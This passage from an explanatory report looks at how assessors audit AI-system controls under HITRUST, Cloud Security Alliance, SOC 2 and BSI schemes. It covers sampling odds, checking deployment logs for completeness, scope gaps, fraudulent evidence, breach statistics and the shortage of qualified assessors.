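- Re-performance: the assessor repeats the control, for example by having an engineer try to release an unapproved prompt in a test environment.

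Under HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* (2026), an assessor can never rely on interviews alone. Engineers tend to describe the process they are supposed to follow, and may not know about the exceptions. Screenshots of settings must date from the assessor's testing period, which lasts at most 90 days. A new control must have run for 90 days before the assessor can test it, so approval checks switched on the week before the assessor arrives would be too new to test.

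Automated controls need less testing than manual ones. If software blocks unapproved prompts, HITRUST asks the assessor to check the setting and try one example. One can be enough because the software applies the same check to every release, as long as nobody changed or bypassed the setting during the year.

The Cloud Security Alliance sets out similar steps for many of its controls. Auditors interview the people responsible, obtain a list of everything the control should cover, confirm that the list is complete, and inspect a sample from it.

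### HITRUST's five levels

HITRUST scores each requirement instead of marking it pass or fail. Its fullest assessment can score five levels, although companies may leave out the last two. Implementation carries 40% of the weight in that assessment, according to *HITRUST scoring 101*, a guide by the consulting firm Wipfli. The lighter versions score only whether the company has implemented the control.

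Suppose the insurer that moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 goes through the fullest assessment. The requirement on model changes has four elements (documentation, testing, approval and release notes). The insurer documents, tests and approves every change, but nobody reads the supplier's release notes.

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Insurer's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A written rule that makes each element mandatory | All four elements | 15 of 15 |
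| Procedure | Written steps that a qualified person could follow | Three of four | 15 of 20 |
| Implemented | Evidence that staff do it on every system | Three of four | 30 of 40 |
| Measured | Regular checks on whether the control works | None | 0 of 10 |
| Managed | Action on the problems that those checks reveal | None | 0 of 15 |
| Total | | | 60 of 100 |

Under HITRUST's (2023) scoring rubric, meeting three of four elements earns 75% of the points for a level. The insurer scores 60 on this requirement, slightly below the 62 that a company needs in each subject area for the general two-year certificate. If the team that makes the changes also counted each month how many changes met each element, the score would rise by 2.5 points to 62.5, even if nobody had read the release notes.

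Good scores on other requirements in the same area can also make up for a weak one. HITRUST (2026) reports in its yearly review of its own results that 65% of the fullest assessments in 2025 ended with at least one corrective action plan, a commitment to fix a requirement the company had not fully met. A buyer should ask to see these plans, because the certificate doesn't show which controls were weak.

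HITRUST's documents differ on how to treat the model-change requirement if the insurer changed no model all year, but the insurer loses no points either way. HITRUST's page on the requirement allows the insurer to mark it as inapplicable. Under the handbook, a lack of changes isn't a valid reason for that, but the assessor can award the full implementation score after checking the change log.

### What a sample can miss

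Suppose the broadband company made 40 changes to its assistant last year and 3 of them lack approval. An assessor picks 8 at random. The first unapproved change has a 32 in 40 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 31 in 39 chance and the third a 30 in 38 chance:

(32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.50

The assessor therefore has about an even chance of finding nothing wrong.

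| Changes sampled, out of 40 | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 25 | 5% |

The first row shows HITRUST's minimum sample. For a control with no fixed schedule, the 2023 rubric requires only three items from a list of fewer than 50, 10% of a list of 50 to 249, and 25 items from a longer list. If a company made 400 changes and the same proportion were unapproved, the sample would have only about a 13% chance of missing them all. The minimum is therefore least likely to catch unapproved changes at companies that change their models least.

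An assessor can always test more than the minimum. With 40 records, there is little reason to sample, since a short program can compare the approval time with the release time for every change. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to read the records, for example to judge whether staff took the risks seriously in an impact analysis.

### Checking that the list is complete

Even a check of all 40 records covers only the changes that someone recorded. HITRUST warns assessors against drawing a sample from a source that contains only items that comply. Its example is a test of whether every computer has anti-virus software, using a list exported from the anti-virus program. A list of changes has the same flaw if it comes from a tracking system that requires an approval before saving a record.

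The deployment log is a better starting point, because the software writes an entry for each release whether or not anyone opened a change record. Suppose the broadband company's log shows 47 releases:

| Releases in the deployment log | Number |
|---|---|
| Match a change record with approval | 37 |
| Match a change record without approval | 3 |
| Return to an earlier approved version, which the on-call engineer may do alone | 2 |
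| Match no change record | 5 |

Excluding the two rollbacks, 8 of 45 changes (18%) went live without approval. An assessor who used only the tracking system would have found 3 of 40 (7.5%).

The assessor then looks up the five unrecorded releases in the model registry. Suppose three are there, with their files but no approval. The company can still test those versions and see what customers received. The other two are missing, which is a more serious finding than the lack of approval because the company may never find out what was running on those days.

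This comparison can also miss a change if an engineer edits a prompt directly on a live server, because the edit may leave no entry in the deployment log. Comparing the live files' hashes with the registry would reveal the edit unless the engineer has since undone it.

The assessor also has to know how the company produced the log. If a compliance platform (software that collects evidence automatically) exported it, HITRUST requires the assessor to confirm that the platform queried the right system for the right dates. An export that starts in February instead of January could accidentally omit a month of releases.

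### Evidence for each kind of control

| Control | What to ask for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Change records, registry, deployment log, test results for sampled versions, hashes of the live files | An engineer changes the live system outside the tracking system |
| Attack testing | The testers' contract and scope, the full report, the version tested, records of repairs and retests | The testers attack the website and servers but not the model |
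| Data access | Permissions for each dataset, login records, past access reviews, dates when leavers lost access | One service account can open every dataset |

The failure in the second row is easy to overlook because the company has a recent penetration test. The report might be called "Customer assistant: no critical findings", while its scope lists only the login page, the web servers and the account service. An assessor who checks only the date would accept it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has auditors confirm that routine penetration tests explicitly include the AI features.

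An assessor can also check the penetration test report against the assistant's chat logs. Testers who attacked the model would have sent it hundreds of odd messages from known accounts. If the logs for those dates show only customers asking about their bills, nobody tested the model, even if the report is titled as a model test.

Assessors miss service accounts because many companies give them a list of people. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check access to models by reading the script that produces the access list and comparing its output with the identity system and login records. The same method works for datasets. Suppose the hospital that trains a fracture model lists 11 people, all with the right permissions, but the login records also show an account called "svc-train" reading the training, validation and test images. An engineer had given the account access to the whole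 storage area one night to get a failed training run working, and nobody reversed the change.

The assessor can confirm this by re-performance. A member of staff runs a small program under the account that tries to open a test image, and the attempt should fail. The assessor then asks who owns the account and when anyone last reviewed it. Missing or incomplete account reviews are common. HITRUST's requirement to review all accounts at least once a year, including system and shared ones, led to more corrective action plans in 2025 than any other requirement.

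### Dates and scope

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company had suitable controls in place on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months. For example, auditors of FAIR Health, a US non-profit that collects health insurance claims, tested samples for about 200 control requirements, covering the 12 months before the examination it completed in December 2024.

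Suppose the broadband company turned off its approval check for three weeks in March. A Type I report dated 30 June would probably not mention it. A Type II report for the whole year would cover those weeks, but the auditor would still have to sample a change made during them to find the lapse. If the company made three of its 40 changes in those weeks, a random sample of eight would miss all three about half the time.

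HITRUST's method falls between the two types. Assessors check settings as they are during the testing period. They also sample past events, such as model changes, from a list that must start no more than a year before testing begins. The list must cover at least 90 consecutive days, so a company can pass with records of events from only the last three months.

A certificate also covers only the systems in its scope, and the company has a large say in choosing that scope. The broadband company could obtain one for "the customer assistant platform" and leave out the cluster where a research team fine-tunes the model on support chats. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer worried about its chat records would learn nothing from it about the cluster, where those records are most likely to leak.

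HITRUST's lighter assessments also let companies exclude outside service providers. In 2025, 14% to 17% of the certificates that involved such providers excluded at least one. The fullest assessment doesn't allow this, so a company whose model supplier can't provide evidence has to accept a non-compliant score for that supplier's part.

Buyers should also check what kind of assessment the certificate is based on. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that BSI, the British standards body, announced in October 2026. In one, BSI tests a finished language-model application for properties such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. In another, it certifies how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. A chatbot could do well in both even if no outsider had tried to extract customer records from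 it.

### Whether certification becomes paperwork

Critics of certification argue, with some justification, that companies learn to produce the documents assessors want. Under HITRUST's weights, a company can earn 35 of 100 points for written policies and procedures before the assessor looks at what its staff do. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it to edit Grok's system prompt. Assessors, like testing firms, also depend on the companies that hire them.

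In a more extreme case, the evidence itself may be false. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a compliance start-up, fabricated evidence of controls and generated fraudulent SOC 2 reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of the allegations. According to the article, such cases are probably unusual, but many buyers accept reports without looking at their scope or method, and so would struggle to spot one.

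Some of HITRUST's rules would make this kind of fraud harder. Assessors must examine the underlying evidence themselves rather than adopt a compliance platform's conclusions. HITRUST also reviews every assessment before issuing a certificate, looking closely at a sample of requirements. These checks still depend on HITRUST receiving genuine evidence. Re-performance is the best protection, because an assessor who watches an unapproved prompt go live can see that the control failed, even if the approval form was forged.

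### Whether enforced standards raise practice

The best case for outside checks comes from industries that have had them longer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven US security regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government and industry. It found that a regime needs an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent.

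The researchers then compared four approaches for developers of the most advanced AI models:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

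These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the case studies are better evidence about how firms respond to rules than about how often attackers succeed. HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance are closest to the third row, which Mitch and colleagues rate poorly because firms would mainly be avoiding damage to their reputation. A supplier that would lose a hospital contract without a certificate has a stronger reason to comply, so certification may work better in markets where large customers insist on it.

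The enforced version would also include in-person inspections and penetration tests by the government, with penalties that could go as far as suspending a company's operations. Because the government would run these tests itself, a company couldn't pass them by choosing a lenient firm or a narrow scope.

HITRUST's figures offer some support for the view that repeated assessment improves security practices. In 2025, companies returning for the fullest assessment averaged 6.4 corrective action plans, compared with 7.2 for all customers. For the middle version of the assessment, the averages were 2.6 and 5.2. Part of the difference may arise because companies that did badly are probably less likely to return, and part may arise because returning companies have become better at satisfying assessors.

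### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

HITRUST says that 99.62% of the environments it had certified reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.41% in 2024. It contrasts this with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had suffered a breach. HITRUST sells the certificates, so it has an interest in the answer, but the comparison has more specific problems:

- The HITRUST figure counts breaches only in the certified systems. The surveys ask about whole companies.
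- The UK survey that HITRUST cites counts any "breach or attack", which is much broader than a breach.
- HITRUST learns of breaches mainly because certified companies have a contractual duty to report them. It also has assessors ask holders of the two-year certificate after one year, and it searches public sources, but a company that never noticed a breach can't report it.
- Companies that pay for a demanding assessment probably had better security to begin with.

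HITRUST also checked the 50 largest of the 710 health-data breaches that a US government website listed in 2025, and found none in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common certification is. Suppose certified organisations had large breaches as often as others. If 2% of the health organisations at risk were certified, the chance that none of the 50 breaches involved one would be about 36% (0.98⁵⁰), so the result would be unremarkable. If 10% were certified, the chance would be only about 0.5%, and the result would be fairly strong evidence that certified organisations have fewer large breaches.

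Certification may well reduce breaches, but these data can't show by how much. They also cover all kinds of certified environments, so they don't show whether the AI requirements prevent breaches. A better study would follow similar companies, some certified and some not, and use a source that counts breaches the same way for both. Cyber insurers could probably do this with their claims records.

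### The shortage of qualified assessors

A good assessor of AI systems has to understand access permissions, statistics and attacks on models, and few people know all three. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of it. The government estimates that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall.

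In June 2026, the UK government launched a consortium to develop the AI assurance profession, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that more than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in the UK, without an agreed standard of competence, a clear career path or a professional body. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assessors need from clients. A professional certificate would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still calling on the AI industry to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

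Until such a certificate exists, a buyer has to judge the assessor as well as the supplier, because a firm with plenty of experience in SOC 2 audits may have none with red-team reports. The buyer could ask who on the assessor's team has tested a language model before, and whether that person worked on this assessment.

Official approval of assessors is also slow. BSI is running its assessment of high-risk biometric systems as a pilot, because it does not yet have the designation it needs to issue certificates under the EU AI Act.

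Reusing earlier assessments lets the available assessors do more assessments. HITRUST reports that assessors spent about a fifth fewer hours on its most comprehensive assessments when the company being assessed inherited controls from a supplier's assessment.

Having more assessors won't help much if companies can't produce the evidence. An assessor can't check who has access to a dataset that the company doesn't know it has, and BSI's research found that only 28% of business leaders knew which data sources their companies used to train or deploy AI models.

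Assessors also depend on the company's cooperation. Even the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make developers share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A private assessor has no such power either, but can refuse to give a passing score without evidence. Refusing puts pressure on the company only if it needs the certificate and can't get one from a less demanding firm.
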